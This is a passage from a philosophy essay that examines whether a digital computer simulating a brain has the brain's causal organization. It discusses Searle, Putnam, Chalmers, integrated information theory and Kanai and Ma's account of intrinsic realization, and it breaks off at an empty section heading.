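Harnad uses the same point against the dancing qualia argument, in which a switch moves a person between two circuits with the same causal topology. Chalmers assumes that the person functions identically on both circuits, so no change in feeling could ever affect her reports. Harnad objects that the change could still be large. She might say truly in one state that she feels, and say so falsely in the other because the argument assumes that her reports stay the same. He claims only that Chalmers can't rule out such an unfeeling double by assumption, not that one could exist. The objection is sound against anyone who takes the argument for a proof. However, Chalmers relies on how implausible it is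 that a person's experience could vanish while all her thinking about it continues, and the objection doesn't make this any less implausible. Harnad also grants here that both circuits have the same organization, and disputes only the step from organization to feeling.

### Symbols and their interpreters

Searle argued in 1990 that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that a physical state is a symbol only because somebody treats it as one. He notes that we define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects, so nobody proposes to make a carburettor out of pigeons. But people do say that one could make a computer out of trained pigeons, or out of cats, mice and cheese, because we define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s. Similarly, an object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only relative to people who use it or regard it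 that way.

Searle distinguishes this argument from his earlier Chinese room argument, in which he assumed that the computer manipulates symbols and denied that this gives it any understanding of their meaning. Here he denies that anything in the machine is a symbol except relative to an observer.

He also rejects the possible reply that 0s and 1s are only shorthand for discrete physical states and the transitions between them. He argues that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role that somebody assigns to it. But he grants that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a run of vi, a text editor. He denies only that this would show that his brain was computing.

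This is a large concession, because Chalmers's definition of implementation requires a pattern of physical transitions that would also hold in circumstances that don't arise, but it doesn't require meaning. He leaves meaning out because some Turing machines have randomly chosen rules that nobody can interpret sensibly, and there must still be a fact about whether a device implements one. Someone who accepts Searle's argument could therefore refuse to call the host's activity computation, but would still have to admit that the host has the brain's causal organization.

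In the register machine that runs the two-part automaton, an observer chooses how to label the voltages, but the labels don't affect how the voltages depend on one another. Suppose we have been reading a high voltage as 1 and now read it as 0 everywhere. Under the old labels, the next y is 1 when exactly one of x and u is 1, and under the new ones it is 1 when x and u are the same. Nothing in the circuit makes either reading the correct one, and Searle is right that the choice is ours. But under both readings, changing the voltage in X at the start of a lap changes the voltage that ends up in Y.

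### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Searle also argues that if computation consists in assigning symbols, it is too common. The wall behind him, he says, would be running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs. If so, the host would have the brain's organization, but so would every big enough wall, and having it would not distinguish the host from a wall.

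Searle doesn't construct the pattern, but Putnam does for his rock, which passes through ABABABA in seven minutes once we group its states suitably. Putnam also argues that being in one group of states, a, causes the rock to enter the other, b. His reason is that someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's state and everything that acted on its surface could work out that b would follow. Chalmers objects that this person would know what will strike the rock during the next minute as well as the present one, and that the earlier state has to lead to the later one without information about the next minute.

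Putnam also considered the objection that the rock might have reached b even if it had not been in a. He replied that such counterfactual claims depend on vague judgements about which imaginary situations most resemble the real one. Chalmers avoids this difficulty by requiring that the rock go from a to b however it came to be in a. That is the kind of generality we expect of a law, and it doesn't involve ranking situations by similarity.

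Putnam's result can be repaired for simple automata, and the repair shows how little a physical system needs in order to implement one. Take a rock with a built-in clock and a dial, and write [3,1] for the state in which the clock is at its third reading and the dial is at position 1. The dial stays at 1 on the actual run, so the system passes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, which we map to A, B, A and so on. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, which alternate with each other and which this run never visits. We map [1,2], [2,2], [3,2] to C, D, C. If somebody had turned the dial to 2, the clock would have taken the system through those states, so every rule of the automaton holds, including the ones this run never uses.

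An automaton with inputs is harder to implement trivially, because its next state depends on the input, whereas a clock advances in the same way whatever happens. For these automata, Putnam made the weaker claim that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every FSA with that behaviour. If so, functionalism, which ties minds to internal organization, would reduce to behaviourism, which ties them to behaviour alone. A system with the right behaviour needs only a dial and an input recorder for the claim to hold. So if FSAs were the basis of minds, two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, provided that both carried a dial and a video camera. Chalmers takes this as a reason to stop describing minds as FSAs and to keep functionalism.

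For an automaton with parts, he answers both the rock and the wall examples with the calculation for 1,000 components of ten values each. A system with random transitions would have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of satisfying any single constraint, and there are at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints, so its odds of satisfying them all are at most one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). Even for the two-part automaton, a random device would pass only about once in 8⁸, or 16.8 million, attempts, because each of the eight rules specifies one of four next states and one of two outputs.

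This calculation takes the mapping as given. Letting a sceptic search for a mapping that fits the wall doesn't help much. Suppose that the wall has 1,000 regions with S distinguishable states each. Each state can stand for any of ten values, which gives 10^(1000 × S) possible mappings. But the wall as a whole has S¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and each must be followed by a state that stands for the right thousand values, so the chance that a given mapping works is one in 10^(1000 × S¹⁰⁰⁰). With ten states per region, the sceptic has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ mappings, each with a chance of one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰³). A larger S makes success even less likely, because the number of mappings grows far more slowly than the number of transitions a mapping must get right. Leaving some of the wall's states out of the mapping wouldn't be enough either, since any mapping needs at least ten states in every region and so must get at least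 10¹⁰⁰⁰ transitions right.

Dividing the system into parts makes implementation difficult. If the same count is applied to an object treated as a single part, on average about one mapping will work. When the object has S states and the automaton has ten states and no inputs, there are 10^S mappings, and each works with a probability of one in 10^S.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Real walls don't behave randomly, so these figures are a strong plausibility argument but not a proof. Chalmers concedes that until we know the ultimate constituents of matter, nobody can prove that ordinary objects don't implement every computation, because every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. He thinks anyone who relied on this possibility would need a remarkably strong argument.

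A loophole also remains for the astronomically large devices mentioned earlier, in which every part stores the whole previous state. A smaller device whose parts each store only their own history and the inputs fails, because the next value of one part usually depends on the present values of others, which that part has not recorded. In the two-part automaton, for example, a part that stored only old values of y and u could not produce the next y, which depends on x. A device that exploits the loophole therefore has to grow explosively in size.

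Chalmers's answer also depends heavily on counterfactuals, which raises a difficulty about experience. Suppose that the two-part automaton rests at (0,0) with no input, and we cut the connection through which u acts on y. Nothing that actually happens in the machine changes, yet it no longer implements the automaton. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that blocking an idle connection while a brain's automaton was running could not alter the experience, and concluded that consciousness doesn't depend on computation. Chalmers replies only that the argument needs a full treatment of its own. Maudlin's objection concerns the link between organization and experience, since both sides can agree that cutting the connection changes the organization.

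The arithmetic doesn't refute Searle's argument about syntax either. Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among program states, would probably rule out the claim that every wall runs every program. He thinks the deeper problem is that symbols depend on an observer, which a tighter definition wouldn't change. But refuting the wall example does remove his most alarming one, and his remaining claim, about symbols, doesn't affect the causal pattern.

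### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, extends the observer argument from symbols to the division of matter into states. It targets the view that experience emerges from "abstract causal topology", whatever the physical material. Lerchner argues that physics is continuous, and that a finite set of meaningful states exists only when an experiencing agent, the mapmaker, divides continuous physics into an alphabet. The fallacy is to mistake the resulting description for a process in the machine. If computation requires an experiencer in this way, it can't produce one.

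He distinguishes simulation, which he defines as mimicry of behaviour, from instantiation, which depends on a system's intrinsic physical constitution. In his view, a non-living artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it physically is and never because of its "syntactic architecture". He concludes that we can assess claims about AI sentience without a complete theory of consciousness.

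Lerchner's argument comes closer than Searle's to denying that the organization is present, because it questions whether the host has the discrete states that the organization relates. But it's doubtful that those states require a mapmaker. A person has to write the eight-row table and decide which voltages to call 0 and 1, but no person is needed to make the cells follow the table. If everyone who could read the register machine died while it was alternating between (0,1) and (1,0), it would go on alternating until the power failed. The grouping of voltages isn't entirely our choice either, since a digital circuit is built to respond the same way to every voltage within a certain band.

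Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They consider the reply that computation is a real feature of physical mechanisms, a view known as mechanistic computationalism and held by philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski. They answer that somebody still has to choose how to individuate the system's states, where to draw its boundaries and how to interpret it, and that the physical facts alone don't determine these choices.

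This answer applies to brains too. Someone who describes a brain as a network of neurons has to decide where one neuron ends, whether glia count as parts, and how long a time step lasts. If the need for such choices showed that a computer lacks an organization, it would show that the brain lacks one too, so the brain would have no organization for the computer to share or fail to share. The critics need a reason why the choices are more arbitrary for the computer. Such a reason might exist, and Kanai and Ma's view depends on distinguishing acceptable divisions from contrived ones, but the need to choose is not itself such a reason.

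Bishop and Nasuto also take up Lerchner's argument that a robot body doesn't help. A robot's sensors turn heat, light and pressure into voltages, which a converter calibrated by its designers turns into numbers. A program processes the numbers, and motors turn the results back into force. Lerchner calls it a "transduction fallacy" to suppose that manipulating the numbers could produce a subject of experience, since the program operates only on numbers. But cells in the visual cortex never encounter light either. The retina turns it into electrical and chemical signals, and the rest of the brain works with those. Bishop and Nasuto can point out that nobody calibrated the retina, and they believe that consciousness depends on self-organizing physical processes grounded in metabolism. That belief may be correct, but it concerns which systems have minds and gives no reason to think that the robot's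 controller lacks a causal organization.

They come close to conceding that the simulating machine has a causal organization. They borrow the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals and symbols. A signal, such as five volts in a circuit, belongs to the physical world and produces a determinate response in a suitable system, while a symbol has a meaning. They say that a robot's computational core manipulates signals, and deny only that it has meaning. If so, the core has physical states that act on one another in determinate ways, as Chalmers's definition requires.

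### Causal powers

The claim that a program lacks the brain's causal powers goes back to Searle's 1980 paper. Searle starts from the propositions that causal features of the brain produce intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, and that running a program is never enough to produce it. He concludes that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that nobody could build such a thing just by designing a program.

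The Chinese room supports the proposition about programs. The most common reply is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle responds that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he would still understand nothing. Chalmers answers that the man's brain supports one automaton and the memorized procedure is another, and there is no reason to expect them to share a mind. He compares the man to someone with an ant inside his skull, who wouldn't share the ant's experiences.

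Searle considered a similar idea and objected that the only evidence for a second mind was that the outputs and the program were right, when the dispute was over whether those are enough for a mind. That objection is fair against someone who relies on the program's answers. The programs he was discussing answered questions about stories and didn't model neurons. Chalmers instead expects a second mind because his version of the room has the causal organization of a Chinese speaker's brain. That reason is only as strong as his case for linking organization with experience. But Searle's argument doesn't challenge the claim that the room has this organization, because he lets the man have "any formal program you like" and still denies that the man understands.

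Chalmers also thinks Searle fails to distinguish the program, which is only a text, from the machine that runs it. The premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning is true of the text but doesn't settle anything about the running machine. This objection answers a bad argument against minds in computers, but it doesn't explain how a machine or a brain comes to mean anything.

In 1990 Searle argued that a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium it runs on, and that physically there is no separate "program level". He recognized a difficulty, which is that we do say pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. He answered that this refers indirectly to the programmer's intentions, just as we might say that a book opens with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

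The comparison with novels doesn't work well. If two otherwise identical computers have vi and emacs in memory, the same key has different effects on them because their memory cells are in different physical states. This would be true even if the contents of memory had arisen by accident, without a programmer. Searle is right that the program adds no powers to those of the circuits, but Chalmers doesn't need it to. Pollock, who treats a change in a virtual machine and the corresponding change in the computer as one event, can also accept that the program adds none. A network of neurons has no powers beyond those of its cells and their surroundings either, and we don't conclude from this that it has no organization.

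Searle's phrase "causal powers" can therefore mean two things. If it means the power to produce a mind, Searle can accept that the host has the brain's organization but argues that it isn't enough for a mind. If it means the power of the guest's parts to affect one another, he would be denying that the host has the organization, but the observation that a program gets all its powers from the hardware doesn't establish this.

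Another of Searle's examples does show that a simulation can lack the organization of what it simulates. He wrote his address on a word processor, which he said simulated a typewriter better than any AI program he knew of simulated a brain, yet no sane person would conclude that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. A word processor does what a typewriter does for its user without needing counterparts to the levers and the carriage. Similarly, a program that reproduced only a person's conversation might be just as unlike a brain inside. Searle's example doesn't count against a neuron-by-neuron simulation, which has a stored value for each neuron and a rule for how each neuron depends on others. To deny that a machine running such a simulation has the brain's organization, a critic would have to examine how the parts of the hardware act on one another, which is where integrated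 information theory begins.

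## The view that only the hardware's own causal structure counts

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, conclude from it that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. Their objection is to brain emulation on conventional computers, not to silicon itself. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, notes that Tononi and Koch expect an electronic device to be conscious if its connections and dynamics resemble the brain's.

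### What the theory measures

Tononi begins with properties that he thinks every experience has, such as being one whole and having definite contents. For each property he states a matching requirement, called a postulate, on any physical system that underlies experience. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved that this is the only way to get from the properties to the postulates.

In IIT, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the ability to affect other things and be affected by them. To measure this power, one intervenes on a system, setting its units to every possible combination of states and recording the probability of each next state. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, hold that a physical system is the resulting table of probabilities, with no mass or charge behind it. Chalmers would find little to dispute so far, because the table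 covers states that never occur, as his conditions on implementation do, and leaves out what the units are made of.

IIT then adds a test of whether the units form one system. Suppose we build the two-part automaton from two gates wired to each other. At each tick, the x gate copies y, and the y gate copies x if the input u is 0 and inverts it if u is 1. If u is 0 and the gates are at (0,1), they always go to (1,0). If we cut the wire from x to y and feed the y gate random signals, the probability of reaching (1,0) falls from 1 to 1/2. IIT measures this loss with a logarithm, as log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), which is one bit. Cutting the wire from y to x also loses one bit. Every way of dividing the pair causes some loss, so the pair is irreducible.

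The quantity is called system integrated information and written φₛ. It depends on the cut that makes the least difference, and it takes causes into account as well as effects. If any cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero. Suppose we add to the pair a third gate that supplies u, and that neither x nor y acts on this gate. The three gates together then have a φₛ of zero, because cutting the influence of x and y on the new gate changes nothing. So each part of an irreducible system must both act on the rest and be acted on by it.

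A second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much structure an irreducible system has. Groups of units within the system have their own causes and effects, which IIT calls distinctions, and relations bind distinctions that overlap. Φ is the sum of the irreducibility of all the distinctions and relations. IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to this structure, so Φ gives the amount of consciousness and the structure's shape determines what the experience is like.

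One consequence, Tononi and Koch argue, is that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, and stops contributing if a drug disables it, even though its activity is the same in both cases. This is close to the result that Maudlin thought absurd when he imagined blocking an idle connection. Proponents of IIT accept this consequence because they think experience depends on what the parts could do.

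### Only the maximum exists

The exclusion postulate matters most for simulation. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φₛ exists as a conscious entity, and IIT calls such a set a complex. Tononi and Koch use the example of two people in conversation. Their brains affect each other, so the pair has some integrated information, but each brain has far more. Two experiences therefore exist, and the pair has none of its own. In a small example network, five subsystems each have a φₛ of 0.19 and the whole network has 0.03, so only the five subsystems are complexes.

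The postulate also applies to the size of units and how fast they update. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a brain whose units turn out to be minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. Single neurons and larger regions would then not be units of that conscious system. By the same rule, one set of physical parts in a computer can't support both a complex of transistors and a complex of simulated neurons. Chalmers, by contrast, allows one computer to support two minds.

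Tononi and Koch defend exclusion as a form of Occam's razor. They argue that if a mechanism already makes its difference within one system, crediting it with the same difference in an overlapping system counts its power twice. This is a stronger reason not to add up the causal powers of the levels than to say that only one level exists. If changes at the two levels are a single event, as Pollock holds, describing that event at both levels doesn't count anything twice.

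### Why the simulated neurons drop out

Tononi and Koch partly rely on an analogy like Searle's. A computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine, and they think that consciousness, like mass, requires real causal power. But the memory cells that store simulated neurons have real effects on one another, so this analogy supports their view no better than Searle's storm analogy does.

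Their other argument is about the computer itself, which they agree is as real as a brain. Applying IIT to it means identifying its physical elements, such as transistors, working out how they affect one another, and finding the sets of elements and time scales at which integrated information peaks. They "suspect" that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each element of a digital circuit connects to few others and they expect its cause-effect power to peak at the fast pace of the computer's clock. They offered this conjecture in 2015 without a calculation.

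The five-cell register machine that runs the two-part automaton shows how a guest can disappear at that pace. Assume that the processor acts only on the cells named in the current instruction and that every other cell keeps its value. During each instruction, the cells X and Y influence the following cells:

| Instruction being executed | X influences | Y influences |
|---|---|---|
| Copy X into SPARE | X, SPARE | Y |
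| Copy SPARE into OUT | X | Y |
| Copy Y into X | nothing | X, Y |
| Write SPARE XOR U into Y | X | nothing |

In every row, at least one of the two cells influences no cell except possibly itself. Cutting off its effects on the rest of the machine changes nothing, so any set of cells that contains both X and Y has a φₛ of zero at every moment. The two directly wired gates, which follow the same eight rules, always form an irreducible pair.

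If we look only once per lap, X and Y affect each other just as the wired gates do. So the guest's causal pattern appears over whole laps but not in single operations. Under Chalmers's conditions, the lap counts as the relevant step. Under IIT, it counts only if it passes further tests, so the theory's rules about coarse levels are important here.

### Different wiring behind the same behaviour

Before turning to programs, proponents of IIT showed that networks with different structures can do the same thing. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) compare a network that contains loops with a feed-forward one, in which signals travel only one way. In place of loops, the feed-forward network passes each element's state down a chain of extra nodes, one for each past time step it must remember. The two networks give the same outputs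 over at least four time steps, for all 6,561 possible input sequences. The looped network is a complex in every state, while the feed-forward one has no integrated information and so, according to IIT, no experience. Critics use such pairs to object to IIT, in what is known as the unfolding argument.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, make a closer comparison among three networks, each with three units called A, B and C. All three perform the same function and also go through equivalent sequences of overall states, so they match on the inside as well as in their outputs. The authors compare them in the same state, with A on and B and C off:

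| Network | φₛ of the whole | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| One | above zero | a single complex with the highest Φ of the three |
| Two | same as network one | a single complex with fewer distinctions and relations, and a lower Φ |
| Three | 0 | two small complexes, each with a low Φ |

The third network falls apart because A acts on B and C but neither acts on A.

Chalmers would also say that the three networks are organized differently, because they implement the same FSA but different CSAs. IIT conflicts with his view only if a machine reproduces the dependencies among the parts, part by part, and still lacks the original's structure.

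### A computer made of 117 gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines a computer that simulates a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which update according to one another's states. The computer, called PQRS′, has 117 gates and reproduces the behaviour of PQRS completely.

PQRS′ is a simple universal computer with a clock and memory registers. It holds its program in memory as data, so the same wiring can simulate different systems. A table of 64 bits is enough to specify any deterministic network of four two-state gates, because it has to give the next state of all four gates for each of their 16 overall states. Loading a different table makes the machine simulate a different network.

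Tononi and colleagues summarize the calculation in a later revision of their essay on free will. PQRS is a single complex with a φₛ above zero, and its structure contains numerous distinctions and relations. The computer's 117 gates together have a φₛ of zero. Some smaller sets within the computer, including the memory registers and the clock, have positive values, but their structures are trivial and do not resemble that of PQRS.

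If even one cut changes nothing, the whole computer has zero integrated information. For example, if a clock drives the other gates and receives nothing back, cutting it off from their influence changes nothing, as with the gate that supplied u. The choice of program doesn't matter, because a new program changes what the registers contain but doesn't add a connection back to the clock. Tononi and colleagues say that the small structures inside PQRS′ would be the same whatever system it simulated. They add that the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of either system, though they leave aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits copy the layout of neurons.

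This is a mathematical result about an idealized machine. Anyone who accepts the definition of φₛ and treats the gates as units must accept that the whole of PQRS′ is reducible, whatever they believe about consciousness. But the result doesn't show that the computer lacks the causal organization of PQRS in Chalmers's sense. If PQRS′ keeps the four simulated states in separate registers and updates them correctly from every starting state, it satisfies his conditions. Concluding from a φₛ of zero that the computer has no experience requires IIT's identity between experience and irreducible structure. Tononi and colleagues don't deny that the computer does what PQRS does, but they say that as a whole it exists for its users, not for itself.

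The extension to brains is also an inference from IIT, and nobody has calculated φₛ for a machine that simulates a brain. Findlay and colleagues write cautiously that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience.

The evidence for IIT itself comes from brains. Tononi and Koch describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. In conscious people the response is widespread and complex. In deep sleep and under general anaesthesia it becomes either local or uniform. They also point out that people can lose almost all of the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, without reporting any loss of consciousness. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's division into small, largely independent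 modules.

These findings support the idea that integration matters, but they don't favour the hardware over the program. Sleep changes how neurons affect one another, and the cerebellum's neurons are connected differently from the cortex's, so a brain automaton would show both differences too. Someone who thinks consciousness requires integration in the automaton can accept all of this evidence and still expect a simulated cortex to be conscious. Tononi and Koch admit that it is hard to imagine directly testing some of IIT's inferences. They defend these as extrapolations from a theory that works well for humans, but a rival theory could fit the human cases equally well and lead to the opposite conclusion about simulations.

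### Whether a coarser level could restore the guest

The zero for PQRS′ applies to its gates, and Tononi and colleagues mention only sets of gates in their summary. This doesn't settle the matter under IIT, because a complex must have more integrated information than every overlapping candidate at any level. A machine with 117 gates has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ sets of gates, and coarser units and longer time steps add many more candidates. Tononi and colleagues concede that an exhaustive search is impossible in practice, so excluding the guest requires a general argument about coarse levels.

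*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) measures cause-effect power at levels where groups of elements count as single units, and finds that new causal properties can appear at those levels. Marshall and colleagues provide a version of this method for the current theory and show, with small simulated systems, that coarse units can have more integrated information than the fine units they consist of. So there is no theorem that the transistor level always has more integrated information than the level of simulated neurons.

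However, Marshall and colleagues limit which coarse units are legitimate. Each must have exactly two states, and its φₛ must exceed that of any smaller set of its constituents. Two coarse units can't share constituents or the surrounding elements that carry their effects during a long time step. These rules are meant to prevent a coarse unit from being credited with causal power that belongs to finer ones.

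The last rule is a serious obstacle to the register machine. Suppose all traffic between X and Y goes through one set of processor gates. Over a lap, those gates carry x's influence on y and y's influence on x. If the gates can be assigned to only one of the two units, the other loses its influence, and the pair becomes reducible even at the level of whole laps. A brain simulation on a single processor would have the same problem with billions of neurons. This argument applies the published rule to a simple design, and Marshall and colleagues do not report such a calculation. A machine with a separate circuit for each connection might pass.

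The other rules create difficulties too. A program might store a neuron's voltage as a 32-bit number, but the coarse unit could have only two states, so the number would have to be reduced to something like "above threshold" or "below threshold". And the 32 memory cells don't affect one another while they hold the number, so it's doubtful that they form an irreducible unit.

The theory is young and its formula is still being refined, so the verdict about a particular machine and level can also depend on the version used. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) uses a revised version of φₛ to re-examine a system of two imperfect AND gates, which sometimes give the wrong output. In an earlier analysis, the pair treated as one coarse unit had more cause-effect power than the pair treated as two units. With the revised formula, which of the two has more depends on how often the gates err.

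### Gates as units, and the weight on exclusion

Kanai and Ma object that taking logic gates as the units is a choice. A proponent of IIT would answer that the units are not chosen, because the right ones are those that maximize φₛ. That answer is available in principle, but a calculation has to begin with some finest level. Findlay and colleagues begin with simple on-off units, whereas a physical gate consists of several transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. Marshall and colleagues define the finest units as the smallest things that anyone could manipulate and observe, and in a real computer those are much smaller than gates.

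This affects PQRS as much as the computer that simulates it. If we built PQRS from ordinary components, its four gates would also consist of transistors, and each gate would have to qualify as a coarse unit before the four could form a complex. The published comparison shows that two diagrams of gates have different structures, but it doesn't show whether real devices built from those diagrams would differ in the same way.

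IIT's conclusion about simulation also depends partly on exclusion. The integration postulate alone implies that the 117 gates as a whole are reducible. But exclusion becomes essential if some coarse description of the computer, such as one in whole laps, turns out to have integrated information. Under exclusion, the guest would then exist only if it had more integrated information than every small complex in the circuits, whereas without exclusion its structure could exist alongside them. Someone who replaced exclusion with a more permissive rule could keep the rest of IIT and allow a computer to have more than one conscious structure.

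Exclusion also makes the guest's consciousness depend on things that seem to have little to do with the guest. Imagine a machine in which φₛ is highest, by a small margin, at the level of the simulated neurons. An engineer then adds connections inside one of its memory chips that raise φₛ there but leave every transition between simulated neurons unchanged. If the φₛ of the chip's circuits now exceeds the guest's, the guest ceases to exist as a conscious entity. A proponent can accept this, just as Tononi and Koch accept that a tiny reduction in the traffic between the brain's hemispheres could suddenly split one mind into two. But nothing in the guest's own workings has changed, which gives anyone who doesn't already accept exclusion a reason to doubt it.

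### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) criticizes proponents of IIT who conclude that human-level AI on conventional hardware can't be conscious. He uses variations on the neuron-replacement thought experiment and finds tensions in IIT's treatment of self-knowledge. He doesn't aim to refute IIT or defend functionalism, and he thinks we should wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious.

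The thought experiment has special force against IIT. According to IIT, as a conventional computer takes over a person's cortex, her main complex loses the neurons that the computer replaces, because the computer's circuits form their own tiny complexes. By the end she would feel almost nothing, though her behaviour would be the same. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such a person could exist, but proponents of IIT already accept similar cases. Tononi and Koch, for example, say that a feed-forward network could match human behaviour and feel nothing.

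The problem of self-knowledge is harder to dismiss, because IIT begins with introspection. Tononi and colleagues say that the essential properties of experience are immediately evident and that denying them is absurd. Suppose the person in the experiment is a proponent of IIT. After the replacement she would still report that her experience was unified and definite, and she would write the same arguments with the same conviction. Her reports would have the same causal structure at the level of neurons and simulated neurons, yet IIT implies that they would now be false. So the process that leads a theorist to write the axioms doesn't depend on whether the axioms are true of the theorist.

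A proponent can reply that the evidence for the axioms is the experience itself, not the process that produces a report of it. Someone who has an experience knows that she has it, even though an unconscious copy would write the same sentences. The reply is consistent, and Chalmers must say something similar about the unconscious duplicates he thinks are conceivable. But he thinks the laws of nature rule out such duplicates, while IIT implies that engineers could build them. So the argument makes IIT's conclusion about computers harder to accept but doesn't show that it is false.

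### A theorem about verified chips

In *The Case for Neurons*, Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig (2024) offer an argument from hardware that avoids this difficulty because it assumes that consciousness makes a difference to what a system does. They call this assumption dynamical relevance. Some theories, such as the computational description of a chip, predict how a system's states change over time without mentioning consciousness. Consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to such a theory if a conscious system's states would change differently from what the theory predicts.

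The other premise concerns how manufacturers make chips. Engineers design a processor to follow a specification, check the design, and test the finished chips. The circuits also suppress deviations, as when a digital gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards 0 or 1. If a chip's states always develop as the specification requires, and a conscious system's states sometimes don't, the chip isn't conscious. This holds for any program the chip runs, including a brain's automaton. Kleiner and Ludwig present this argument as a no-go theorem, a type of result, familiar in physics, showing that certain assumptions rule something out.

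The debate is about the deduction's premises. Kleiner and Ludwig say that they don't establish dynamical relevance. Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject dynamical relevance because they think the ordinary laws of physics are enough to predict what neurons do. One can also question what testing proves, since tests show only that a chip follows its specification on the programs engineers try. If consciousness caused deviations only when a chip ran the right kind of program, ordinary tests might never reveal them, although the deviations would still have to be large enough to overcome the correction built into every gate.

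If dynamical relevance is true, the replacement experiment has a different outcome. Chips that suppressed the effects of consciousness would fail to reproduce some of what the neurons did, so the person's behaviour could change along with her experience, and she might report the change. One could try to add the effects of consciousness to the brain's automaton as extra rules. The computer would then simulate those effects while its own circuits followed their specification exactly, and the theorem would still imply that it wasn't conscious.

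The theorem doesn't support the claim that the computer lacks the brain's causal organization, since Chalmers's conditions require a chip that never departs from its specification. The theorem also doesn't fit naturally with IIT. Tononi and colleagues say that consciousness causes our actions, but they distinguish causing from predicting, and they accept that the states of the finest units are enough to predict what the larger ones will do. On that account, consciousness needn't make events depart from what was predicted. IIT also allows an electronic device with brain-like connections to be conscious, whereas Kleiner and Ludwig's argument would rule out consciousness in the same device if its manufacturer had designed and verified it to follow a digital specification.

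## The view that it depends on how the simulation is built

Kanai and Ma take a position between Chalmers's and IIT's. They agree with proponents of IIT that an organization must belong to the machine itself and not to a description of it, but they don't assume that its parts must be gates or transistors. On their view, knowing that a computer simulates a brain isn't enough to tell whether it has the brain's organization, because two programs could simulate the same brain on the same computer and perhaps only one would give the computer that organization.

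### Simulating, implementing and realizing

Kanai and Ma say that a machine externally simulates a brain when an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's states. A machine implements the brain's automaton, in roughly Chalmers's sense, when there is a mapping under which it follows all the automaton's rules. Intrinsic realization also requires the states in the mapping to be the machine's own. Each group of physical states that counts as one state of the automaton must make a real difference to how the machine behaves and responds to interference.

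No silicon machine could duplicate a brain in their narrow sense of the word, but it could still realize the brain's organization.

Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial shows why implementation might not be enough. It satisfies every counterfactual of a simple automaton, yet the grouping of clock readings into states A and B comes from whoever drew up the mapping. Kanai and Ma need the objective standard for such groupings that Chalmers did without, and they propose five conditions for a division into states to be intrinsic to a system:

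- Physical processes inside the system cause the transitions between states.
- Interventions change the states in a systematic, lawful way.
- Renaming the variables leaves the structure unchanged.
- Each state owes its identity to its causal role and not to a meaning that someone assigns to it.
- The present state, the intervention and the input together fix the next state.

Describing the register machine by x alone violates the last of these. When x is 0, the next x could be 0 or 1, depending on y, so "x is 0" isn't a complete state of the machine. A film of a brain fails the conditions because altering one frame has no effect on the next. It's less clear that the conditions exclude the rock with the clock and the dial, since the clock causes the transitions and turning the dial changes the state in a lawful way. Requiring the machine to match the automaton part by part probably excludes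 more trivial cases than the five conditions do.

### Testing the inside as well as the outside

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma identified a system's functional states from its inputs and outputs alone. They counted two states as the same if every possible sequence of future inputs would lead to the same outputs. This works for the two-part automaton because its present output is x and its next output is y, which together distinguish all four states. But by this criterion, any device with the right outputs has the right functional states, even one that looks up its answers in a list.

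They now think that this standard misses differences in internal mechanism that may matter to consciousness. The new standard also covers interventions on internal parts and readings of them, singly or together. In the small automaton, for example, one can set x, y or u to a chosen value and then follow x, y, the output, or x and y jointly. A machine realizes a brain's organization if its states, inputs, interventions and readings can be matched one to one with the brain's so that corresponding interventions in corresponding states always lead to corresponding readings. If the organization that matters includes a body or its surroundings, the machine needs counterparts of those too.

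### What follows if a machine passes

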